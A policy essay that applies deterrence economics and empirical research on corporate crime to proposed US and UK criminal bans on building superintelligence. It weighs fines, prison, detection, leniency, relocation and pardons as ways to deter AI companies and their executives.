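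Criminal law also punishes a reckless act more severely if it kills someone. A man who fires a gun into an occupied house without meaning to hit anyone can be guilty of murder if someone dies. If no one is hit, the most serious reckless endangerment charge in New York carries up to seven years in prison. Supporters of the bills can reply that one bullet threatens a few people rather than billions. If they are right about the danger, that justifies a maximum well above seven years for an executive who saw the risk and ignored it. It doesn't justify a life sentence for a researcher who never noticed the risk, but the UK bill would cover that researcher too.

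## What deterrence theory predicts for a well-funded AI company

The standard economic theory of crime implies that the fines in the current bills are much too small to deter a leading AI company that expects a forbidden model to be very valuable. Prison is a stronger threat to the executives who decide whether to build the model, but only if they think officials will discover the project before it succeeds.

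### Comparing the gain with the expected punishment

The theory comes mostly from the economist Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974). In the theory's simplest form, a violation is worthwhile for a company when G > pF, where G is how much more the company gains by breaking the law than by obeying it, p is the chance of punishment, and F is the size of the punishment.

The table uses two unconfirmed figures for OpenAI and assumes a 20% chance of punishment. In September 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which investors had not yet agreed to.

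| Penalty | Size | Expected cost | Share of $1.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day for a year, the minimum in Hawley's evaluation bill | $365 million | $73 million | 0.005% |
| 10% of turnover, as in the UK bill | $7 billion | $1.4 billion | 0.1% |
| Dissolution | $1.4 trillion | $280 billion | 20% |

A year of the daily fine would cost the company about 0.5% of its revenue. The UK fine is much larger, but an illegal project would still be profitable if it raised the company's value by more than 0.1%. The unconfirmed figures make little difference to this result. With the $40 billion in revenue that the press reported in August and the $852 billion valuation from March, the expected cost of the UK fine is about 0.09% of the company's value.

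Suppose the company expects a forbidden model to raise its value by 10%, or $140 billion. At a 20% chance of punishment, the fine would have to exceed $700 billion, or ten years of revenue, to deter it. If officials could raise the chance to 80%, the fine would still have to exceed $175 billion, or two and a half years of revenue.

A ban also reduces the gain from breaking it, because a company can't openly sell a model that is illegal to possess. The company could still secretly use the model to improve its legal products, which might be worth a great deal if the model can automate AI research. But the share price won't reflect a model that investors don't know about, so executives hoping to profit quickly from their shares would gain less.

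### Why prison changes the calculation

The company pays the fine, but its executives decide whether to break the law. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, asked why a government should punish employees if the company already has to pay for the harm. They answered that a company often can't punish its own staff severely enough. If it dismisses an employee, she may find another job, and if it sues her, it can't collect more than she owns.

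In their example, an accident would cause $500,000 of harm. The chance of an accident is 4% if an employee is careless and 1% if she takes precautions, which require effort equivalent to $2,000. Her precautions reduce the expected harm by $15,000, so they are well worth taking. But the company can at most withhold her pay of about $32,000 after an accident, and reducing the chance of that by three percentage points is worth less than $1,000 to her, so she will be careless. If the government can also fine her $100,000, she stands to lose about $133,000. The precautions are then worth about $4,000 to her, so she will take them.

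By the same reasoning, prison can deter people who couldn't pay a large enough fine. It also reduces the company's ability to protect its executives, because the company can't serve their sentences for them. It can sometimes cover their fines. Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, lets a company reimburse an executive's criminal fine if she acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to believe that her conduct was unlawful. Congress could prohibit such payments in an AI ban, as it did in the law against bribing foreign officials.

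A company can pay an executive in advance for risking prison. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, employees who might go to prison demand higher wages, so the employer bears part of the cost. If an executive would accept a 20% chance of prison for an extra $50 million, a company that expected to gain $140 billion could easily afford it. An explicit agreement would be excellent evidence of conspiracy, but shares can also compensate her for the risk. An executive who owns 0.1% of a company worth $1.4 trillion would gain $140 million if an illegal project raised its value by 10%.

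Against that, a 20% chance of serving four or five years is an expected sentence of ten months to a year. Some people would take that gamble, but many wouldn't. Somebody who already has $1.4 billion has less use for another $140 million than most people would, and may have more to lose from a criminal record.

Polinsky and Shavell also recommend punishing employees only if they were negligent, while the company pays for the harm regardless of fault. An executive who knows she will be safe if she takes proper care has a very strong reason to take it, whereas under strict liability she might go to prison anyway. This is an economic reason, in addition to fairness, to require some fault. They also warn that court errors can cause the kind of overdeterrence that worried the Supreme Court in *Ruan*, which is a real risk for a ban whose central terms are hard even for experts to apply.

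### When the offender has too little to lose

In theory, a government could make up for a low chance of punishment with a larger fine. A 2% chance of a $70 billion fine has the same expected cost as a 20% chance of a $7 billion fine, and it requires fewer investigators. But this stops working when the fine exceeds what the company can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed people and firms in this position, and Shavell (2005) notes that they take part in dangerous activities too often because they will never bear the full cost.

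If superintelligence could kill everyone, every AI company could cause more harm than it could pay for. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh the benefits of safety rules. At that value, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people has an expected cost of $80 trillion. That is 57 times the company's reported $1.4 trillion valuation, so no fine could make it pay for such a risk.

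The problem is worse for a start-up that is running out of money. If it will close in three months unless its next model succeeds, it loses almost nothing when a court dissolves it. Its founders can still go to prison, so that threat matters more for small companies than for large ones.

### Why detection must come before completion

Becker's condition assumes that courts will still be able to punish the offender afterwards, which someone building superintelligence may not believe. If the system works as she hopes, her company could become so powerful, or so useful to the government, that nobody would dare to prosecute it. If the system turns out as badly as supporters of the ban fear, there may be no courts left. In both cases, she discounts any penalty that comes after the project is finished.

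Let q be the chance that officials discover the project before completion, and r the chance that they would normally discover and punish it afterwards. Let s be the chance, in the developer's own opinion, that completing the system puts her beyond the law's reach. If early discovery always leads to conviction, her expected sentence is:

[q + (1 − q)(1 − s)r] × F

Suppose the sentence is ten years, r is 50% and s is 80%. If officials never discover projects early, the founder's expected sentence is one year, compared with five if she thought the law could always reach her. Raising the sentence to 40 years increases the expected sentence to only four years. If the sentence stays at ten years but officials have a 40% chance of discovering the project before completion, the expected sentence is 4.6 years. A government that wants to deter overconfident founders should therefore spend more on inspectors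 before it considers longer sentences.

ControlAI's draft includes several ways to find a project early. Large suppliers of computing power would have to report regularly how much of their capacity goes to each major customer. An unexplained increase could justify an inspection, because the Home Secretary can send inspectors when there are reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is about to commit the main offence. The inspectors can test a model without letting the company watch or keep the results, which makes it harder for the company to train its next model to pass. If each visit has an independent 30% chance of exposing an illegal project, three visits have a 66% chance.

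### How heavier penalties can discourage monitoring

A company's managers can usually find violations by their own staff more easily than the government can. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, showed that a large fine can discourage managers from looking if the company is liable however carefully it monitors. Monitoring deters some employees, but it also produces evidence that the government can use against the company for the violations that still occur.

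*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997) gives an example in which monitoring employees leaves a company worse off. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the government has a one in five chance of detecting each violation, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines, even though it has prevented two violations. Increasing the fine doesn't help, because the company would still expect to pay 50 percent more with monitoring than without it.

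The threat of dissolution can create a similar problem for a different reason. In *Corporate Crime and Deterrence*, Hamdani and Klement (2008) imagine a firm with assets of 100 and two employees who will both commit fraud unless the firm stops them. The government discovers every fraud. Moderate monitoring has a 20% chance of stopping each employee, and extensive monitoring has a 50% chance.

If a single fraud closes the firm, its expected loss is 96 with moderate monitoring and 75 with extensive monitoring, so extensive monitoring saves it 21. If the firm instead pays a fine of 50 for each fraud, its expected losses are 80 and 50, so extensive monitoring saves it 30. A firm that could buy extensive monitoring for 25 would therefore do so under the fines but not under the threat of closure, because stopping one fraud saves it nothing if the other closes it anyway.

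Hamdani and Klement accept that dissolution can be a powerful threat if the firm can prevent every violation. An AI company can usually prevent a very large training run, which needs senior managers' approval and thousands of chips running for weeks. It has much less control over small experiments by hundreds of researchers, or over abilities that a model gains unexpectedly. This is another reason to reserve dissolution for violations in which senior managers took part.

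Arlen and Kraakman propose making the penalty depend partly on what the company did to prevent and report violations. If a company can avoid a fine by monitoring properly, and the expected fine for not monitoring is twice the cost of monitoring, the company will save money by monitoring. Employees are also more likely to believe that the company will check their work, since they know it would be fined for failing to.

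But Arlen and Kraakman would keep a substantial penalty even for companies that did everything the law required. A court can check whether a company kept logs and tested its models, but it can't easily tell whether a bonus scheme pressured researchers to ignore warnings. The remaining penalty gives the company a reason to fix the scheme itself.

### Self-reporting and leniency

Clause 23 of the UK draft follows part of this approach. It requires a self-reporting scheme, and to qualify, people must show that they took prescribed measures to avoid committing an offence. A laboratory that followed the rules and found an unexpected ability in its model would have a reason to tell the government. But a laboratory that had skipped a required precaution might get no protection, so it would have a strong reason to delete the test results.

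The scheme must also reduce the liability of anyone who gives material help in identifying, investigating or prosecuting another person's offence, provided they do so before they are under investigation. Because a company is legally a separate person from its staff, it could apparently qualify by reporting a rogue engineer. The clause doesn't specify how large the reduction must be, and few people would come forward if the regulations offered a third off a life sentence.

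Competition law offers a stronger incentive to confess. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has allowed the first company that confesses to a price-fixing cartel, and meets certain conditions, to avoid criminal charges. Only the first company qualifies, so each member risks prosecution if another confesses first. A secret training run may involve only one company, but offering immunity to the first person inside it who confesses could work in the same way.

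Suppose an executive faces ten years in prison if convicted, and officials have a 20% chance of convicting her if everybody keeps quiet. Her expected sentence is two years. If she also sees a 30% chance that a colleague will confess first and testify against her, it rises to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 years. An executive who would accept three years in prison for her share of the profits would keep quiet in the first case and confess in the second.

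If the law offers leniency, a company might train a forbidden model, learn how it works, and then report it to avoid punishment. Under the UK draft, a court orders forfeiture of the model only after a conviction, so a company that reported itself and avoided trial might keep it. The regulations should require anyone who seeks leniency to surrender the model and all records of how to build it, though the researchers would still remember some of what they had learned.

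### Obeying because rivals must

The calculation so far assumes that the company's gain doesn't depend on what its rivals do. Some AI leaders say they would prefer a slower pace if everyone agreed to it. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed. If they mean it, a ban could give each company what it wants by stopping the others, and a fairly modest penalty might be enough to deter them.

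Game theorists call this an assurance problem. Suppose that two companies must choose whether to obey a ban or build a forbidden system, and that the results for one of them, in billions of dollars, are:

| | Rival obeys | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Company obeys** | 100 | 0 |
| **Company builds** | 90 | 60 |

The company does best if it and its rival both obey the ban, because that avoids an expensive and dangerous race. But if it obeys while its rival builds, it loses everything. Without a penalty, it will obey only if it thinks its rival is more than 86% likely to obey. An expected penalty of $40 billion for building lowers that threshold to 29%. This makes it much easier for the companies to trust each other, although a company that is sure its rival will build still does better by building too.

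The argument fails if a company would rather be the only one that builds. If the 90 in the table were 150, the company would build even if it were certain that its rival would obey and the expected penalty were $40 billion. We can't tell from public statements which situation the companies are in. A chief executive who privately hopes to win the race has just as much reason to call for a general slowdown as one who fears the race, because both benefit if their rivals slow down.

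What a company will accept before a ban takes effect is a better test of its sincerity. If it lets inspectors see its computing records, its rivals have evidence that it isn't building in secret. They have reason to doubt a company that supports a ban but fights the inspections. Deterrence still matters even if most leading companies are sincere, because a single company that doesn't believe superintelligence is dangerous could persuade the rest that obeying the ban would leave them behind.

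### Moving abroad

A company can also avoid a penalty by leaving the country. It will move if that costs less than both giving up the project and risking punishment at home, so the cost of moving limits how much the law can deter. If moving would cost $100 billion and the chance of punishment is 20%, a penalty above $500 billion makes moving cheaper than breaking the law at home. If the company expects to gain more than $100 billion from the project, raising the penalty further won't make it give up the project, because it would move instead.

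Moving abroad would be slow and expensive for a company with huge American data centres. It would need electricity, thousands of staff willing to emigrate, and chips that the US government could refuse to let it export. The British branch of an American company could move a project to California much more cheaply. It might even leave a few researchers in London, because the UK draft covers work only if a substantial part of the steps behind it takes place in the United Kingdom.

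Executives who moved to a country with no ban might also be safe from arrest. Extradition treaties generally require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so that country would probably have no legal basis for handing them over. A country that wanted its own AI industry might invite them.

Both bills treat a ban in one country as insufficient. The American bill would direct the government to seek agreements to stop anyone from developing superintelligence "anywhere in the world", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. ControlAI's draft would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban with inspections and measures to persuade other countries to join. Until such an agreement existed, the threat of punishment would work best in countries that AI companies find hard to leave, which at present are mainly the United States and, for Chinese companies, China.

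### Pardons and non-enforcement

The chance of punishment depends on more than detection. Suppose officials have a 60% chance of discovering a violation, prosecutors bring charges half the time, juries convict 80% of those charged, and 70% of those convicted aren't pardoned. The chance that an executive is punished is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 17%. Doubling the number of inspectors wouldn't deter her much more if she expects the president to protect her.

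That expectation wouldn't be unreasonable in the United States. The president can pardon people for federal crimes before they are even charged, as Gerald Ford did for Richard Nixon, and Congress can't take that power away. In March 2025 President Trump pardoned the founders of BitMEX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had broken money-laundering rules. He also pardoned the company behind it, which a judge had ordered to pay $100 million two months earlier. An AI company would have more to offer a government than BitMEX did, especially if officials thought its banned model could help them against China.

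A president can't pardon state crimes, so a matching ban in California or Texas would make a federal pardon less valuable. Congress could also let state attorneys general or rival companies ask a federal court to halt an illegal project. Rivals have a strong reason to watch each other, and a court order could come before the system was finished. If the president's administration were the only enforcer, a company without allies in the White House might reasonably suspect that a better-connected rival could ignore the ban, and might decide that obeying it was too risky.

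## Evidence on whether criminal penalties deter companies and managers

Companies tend to obey the law more when inspectors visit often and act on what they find. Researchers have found much less evidence that heavier punishment improves behaviour, and the largest review of the subject doesn't separate prison from fines. In the United States the threat of prison is also weaker than the statutes suggest, because prosecutors usually don't charge any individuals when a company settles a criminal case.

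### The largest review

In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) found 265 studies published before 2012 that measured how laws, punishments and inspections affected corporate offending, but many reported too little data for the review's calculations.

The table gives average correlations from studies that compared individuals or companies without following them over time. A positive number means more enforcement was associated with less offending. An asterisk marks a result that is unlikely to be due to chance.

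| Government action | Individuals | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment, including fines and prison | 0.03 (11 results) | 0.08 (10 results) |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | 0.10* (2 results) | −0.06 (18 results) |
| Several methods combined | 0.10* (5 results) | 0.11* (6 results) |

Even the strongest of these correlations, 0.11, is weak. Squaring it shows that enforcement would account for roughly 1% of the variation in offending between companies. For financial crimes, punishment was associated with less offending by companies but more by individuals, which weakens the case for relying on personal liability. However, that comparison rests on very few studies.

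The negative figure for inspections may also be misleading. Simpson and colleagues conjecture that too much regulation might provoke defiance. A simpler explanation is that agencies inspect the companies they suspect, and the inspectors then record violations that nobody would otherwise have noticed. Eight other results, which compared groups of companies, showed a large effect in the expected direction.

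Older studies and those with weaker designs tended to find more deterrence, so the true effect of punishment could be even smaller than the table shows. But official records miss undiscovered crimes. If stricter enforcement prevents some crimes and uncovers others, the recorded total may not change.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) analysed 80 results from 58 studies and again found that mixed strategies deterred offending more consistently than single ones. 3ie, a nonprofit that appraises research, has high confidence in Simpson and colleagues' review but low confidence in this article. Braithwaite's response, *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), praised the article but pointed out the limits of most of its tests. It remains unclear which mixture works best. For an AI ban, the finding modestly supports combining inspections, orders and criminal charges, as both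 superintelligence bills do.

### Detection and longer sentences

Research on ordinary crime is clearer about the effect of long sentences. In *Deterrence*, Nagin (2013) reviewed studies of policing, imprisonment and the death penalty and found that increases in police presence consistently deterred crime, while lengthening already long sentences had at most a modest effect.

One explanation, which Nagin discusses in a later chapter also called *Deterrence*, is that getting caught harms people whatever the sentence, because friends, family and employers disapprove. This probably applies strongly to executives. An indictment could end a chief executive's career whether the maximum sentence is five years or 20.

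Most of these studies concern burglars, robbers and other street criminals, who often act on impulse. An executive has months to think about a training run and lawyers to explain the penalties, so she might pay more attention to sentence length. Still, the evidence gives little reason to expect that raising a maximum sentence from 20 years to 30 would add much deterrence.

The research firm NSI (2024) ranks the speed of punishment second in importance for deterrence, after its likelihood and ahead of its severity. White-collar cases are slow, taking about three years to reach a sentence, according to TRAC's *Federal Prosecution of White-Collar Crimes Receiving Less and Less Attention* (2025), an analysis of Justice Department records by a nonprofit research group. Nagin notes that the effect of speed is ambiguous even in theory, since some people would rather get a prison term over with.

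### What managers say they would do

Surveys avoid the problem of undiscovered crime by asking people about their own behaviour. Nagin's *Criminal Deterrence Research* (1998) concluded that, with few exceptions, people who think punishment is more likely or would be worse for them report committing fewer crimes.

In a well-known 1996 survey on corporate crime, the criminologists Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson gave business students and executives short stories about managers who could fix prices, pay bribes, falsify sales figures or break pollution limits, and asked how likely they would be to do so themselves. People who thought the act was seriously wrong said they wouldn't do it, and the threat of punishment made almost no difference to them. Those with weaker moral objections responded to the risk of legal penalties and of losing other people's respect. Whether a supervisor had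 ordered the act also affected respondents' answers.

Survey respondents have no bonus at stake and no rival about to overtake them, so their answers may be more law-abiding than their conduct would be. In 1991, John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai got closer to real behaviour by comparing the views of 410 Australian nursing-home managers with inspectors' ratings of their homes. Managers who expected severe penalties did not comply noticeably better. The expected chance of detection by state inspectors was somewhat related to compliance, but deterrence theory as a whole explained little.

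### Inspections, fines and confessions

Environmental research gives stronger support for enforcement. Gray and Shimshack (2011) concluded in their review, *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, that inspections and penalties reduce both violations and emissions. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) studied American pulp and paper mills and found that in the year after a state fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds. Warnings without a fine had no detectable effect. Other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill, apparently because they concluded that the regulator was serious.

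Inspectors don't choose factories at random, which makes such results hard to interpret. A 2012 study by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson largely avoided this problem because California's workplace safety agency had used a lottery to select some sites for inspection. Injury claims fell by 9.4% at inspected workplaces compared with similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't.

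These studies mostly measure the effects of inspections and civil fines, so they can't show how much the threat of prison adds. In fiscal year 2011, the Environmental Protection Agency conducted 19,000 inspections and completed 3,241 civil cases but only 250 criminal ones, according to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012). Alm and Shimshack, in *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, warn that deterrence can't fully explain how companies treat the environment. Some plants pollute far less than their permits allow, which fear of a fine doesn't easily explain.

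There is also some evidence that leniency programmes deter cartels. The economist Nathan Miller studied the US leniency programme for price-fixing cartels and found that the number of cartels officials discovered rose soon after the programme's expansion in 1993, then fell below its earlier level, as one would expect if the programme first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. Miller had to infer the number of hidden cartels from a statistical model, so his result is less certain than a direct count.

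### Laws that make managers personally responsible

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes executives certify financial reports. In 2008 Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that after the Act passed, American companies relied less on accounting adjustments to make their earnings look better. They relied more on business decisions, such as cutting research spending to meet a profit target, which auditors find harder to challenge. The Act changed many rules at once, just after the Enron scandal, so the study can't isolate the effect of certification. An AI company might similarly respond to a limit on training runs by putting more effort into methods that the limit doesn't cover.

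Britain's senior managers regime requires banks to name the executive responsible for each important area, and regulators can fine that person for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a violation. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was improving behaviour. However, firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules are working, and the survey didn't measure misconduct.

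Britain also made it a crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years, for a senior banker to make a reckless decision that causes the bank to fail. This is close to what the superintelligence bills would do, but the British offence applies only if the bank fails. Few British banks have failed since it took effect in 2016, so it has barely been tested.

### How often prosecutors charge individuals

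*The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (Garrett, 2015) studied 306 agreements from 2001 to 2014 in which federal prosecutors postponed or dropped charges against a company that met certain conditions. Prosecutors charged individuals in only 34% of these cases. Most of the 414 people charged were middle managers, while 26 were chief executives and 13 were presidents.

Prosecutors convicted 308 of the 414, and 128 of those received jail terms, averaging 40 months. Judges dismissed charges against 52 people before trial, and juries acquitted 11. Garrett thinks prosecutors failed far more often than is typical in white-collar cases, partly because large companies are so complex that it is hard to show what one person intended.

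These figures allow a rough estimate of a chief executive's risk of jail. If each of the 26 came from a different company, prosecutors charged the chief executive in about 8.5% of settlements. If chief executives were convicted and jailed at the same rates as everyone else charged, their chance of jail was 0.085 × 0.74 × 0.42, or about 2.6%. The risk for a guilty chief executive would be higher, because many of the chief executives at these companies had probably done nothing criminal. But the estimate covers only crimes that officials had already discovered. In a later study, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light.

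Garrett's data leave out companies that pleaded guilty or went to trial, and violations of a ban on AI development might attract more attention than a typical bribery case. Even so, the 20% chance of punishment in the earlier calculations looks too high for a chief executive, unless prosecutors treat AI cases very differently.

### Federal enforcement to 2026

Federal prosecutors filed 10,269 white-collar cases in fiscal year 1994 and 4,332 in 2024, according to TRAC. Only 44 of the 2024 cases were against companies. *Texas’ top 10 white-collar crime cases of 2025* (Tomaso, 2026) reported that the total fell by another 10% in the year to September 2025. The decline may have stopped since then. The Economist's *There’s never been a better time to commit financial fraud* (2026) counted 2,008 cases in the six months to March 2026, a rate of just over 4,000 a year.

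Most of these cases are frauds, including tax fraud and identity theft, so they are a poor measure of how vigorously prosecutors would enforce a technology ban. They better indicate the government's capacity for complex cases, which has shrunk. *US Department of Justice loses a quarter of its lawyers* (Wiggins, 2026) describes an unusual loss of staff. The department also dropped 23,000 criminal investigations in the first six months of President Trump's second term as it shifted resources to immigration (Morales and Armstrong, 2026, *Trump’s Justice Department Dropped 23,000 Criminal Investigations in Shift to Immigration*). In *Trump Cancels Enforcement Against Corporate Criminal Defendants* (2026), Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of the administration, counts 205 corporations that benefited from cancelled enforcement.

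The Justice Department's Fraud Section, however, charged 265 individuals in 2025, over 10% more than in 2024, and brought 15 corporate cases, up from 13, according to Mondaq's *Takeaways From DOJ Fraud Section's 2025 Year In Review*. But 194 of the 265 were accused of health care fraud. The government can still prosecute a type of crime vigorously when it makes doing so a priority, and it would need to give a ban on AI development the same priority.

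Companies that report their own crimes have clearer protection under a March 2026 policy that applies across the US Department of Justice. Prosecutors should not charge such a company if it cooperates fully and fixes the problem promptly, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company must also give up its profits from the crime and compensate victims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Issues Corporate Enforcement Directive*. An AI company that reported a banned model before selling it might have no profits to give up.

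Under another directive, from October 2026, fraud prosecutors must give "great weight" to management involvement, concealment and threats to safety or security. All of these could count against an AI company that secretly trained a banned model. However, prosecutors may face resistance from their superiors. CBS News' *You can't put a company in jail* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the department's third-ranking official, Stanley Woodward, opposes corporate prosecutions in principle and has often intervened in pending cases.

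*DOJ Enforcement Vacuum Opens a Strategy Window for Defendants* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) notes that a later US attorney can reopen a dropped case.

### Clemency for executives

A pardon removes that risk for federal crimes. The BitMEX founders received pardons in 2025, and so did Trevor Milton, the founder of the electric-truck company Nikola, who had been sentenced to four years in prison for misleading investors. President Trump pardoned him in March, while he was free during his appeal. The pardon also ended prosecutors' attempt to make him repay shareholders hundreds of millions of dollars.

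Tim Leiweke's case is more troubling for deterrence. The Justice Department charged him in July 2025 with rigging the bidding for a university arena in Texas while he was chief executive of the venue company Oak View Group. He denied it. Trump pardoned him in December, before trial, although Trump's own administration had brought the charge.

Presidents pardoned wealthy defendants before Trump. In 2001 Bill Clinton pardoned Marc Rich, a commodities trader who had fled the country to avoid tax and other charges. Pardons remain rare compared with the thousands of white-collar convictions, so they should hardly affect what an ordinary manager expects, but the head of a leading AI company has much better access to a president. Notter writes in *DOJ Shifts Raise Ethics Questions For White Collar Defense* that recent changes in clemency and the dismissal of charges have created ethical grey areas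 for defence lawyers, which suggests that some clients now see political help as a realistic option.

### How far the evidence applies to AI companies

Results on inspections should carry over fairly well to very large training runs. Like a paper mill, a big data centre stays in one place, uses a lot of electricity and keeps records an inspector can check. There are also only a few leading AI companies, so each would hear immediately if the government punished another. Results on pollution apply less well to dangerous capabilities, because an inspector can measure the chemicals in a river much more reliably than a model's ability to automate research.

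The biggest difference is how much a company gains by breaking the law. A mill that pollutes saves the cost of treating its waste, and a moderate fine can outweigh that. We can't infer from the mills' response to fines how a company would respond if it expected a forbidden model to add $140 billion to its value. The same effect might require larger penalties, but nobody has studied corporate crimes with gains on that scale closely enough to say how much larger.

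Motives may differ too. Hardly anyone thinks price-fixing is morally good, but some AI developers believe that superintelligence would cure diseases and end poverty. In Paternoster and Simpson's survey, moral objections made the threat of punishment unnecessary for many people. A developer who thinks she has a moral duty to build the system has a moral reason to break the law, and punishment may have little influence on her.

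In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies. Chinese guidelines already prohibited implanting edited embryos, but he hoped to make medical history. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China has since made implanting edited embryos a specific crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years. We don't know whether a clear criminal law would have stopped him, or how many other scientists obeyed the guidelines.

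A criminal ban may deter more than these studies suggest, because most of them measure what happens when a government enforces an existing law somewhat more or less strictly, rather than comparing a ban with no ban. Many of the directors, investors and engineers a company needs would refuse to join a plainly illegal project, even if the chance of prison were small. Introducing the first credible ban could therefore have a much greater effect than adding ten years to the sentence for violating an existing one.

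But a superintelligence ban also needs a higher success rate than most laws. Cutting water pollution violations by two-thirds would be an excellent result. Suppose five companies each have a 30% chance of building a forbidden system, and enforcement cuts that chance by two-thirds, to 10%. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one builds it falls from 83% to 41%. Getting that below 5% would require reducing each company's chance to about 1%, and none of the studies found deterrence nearly that strong.
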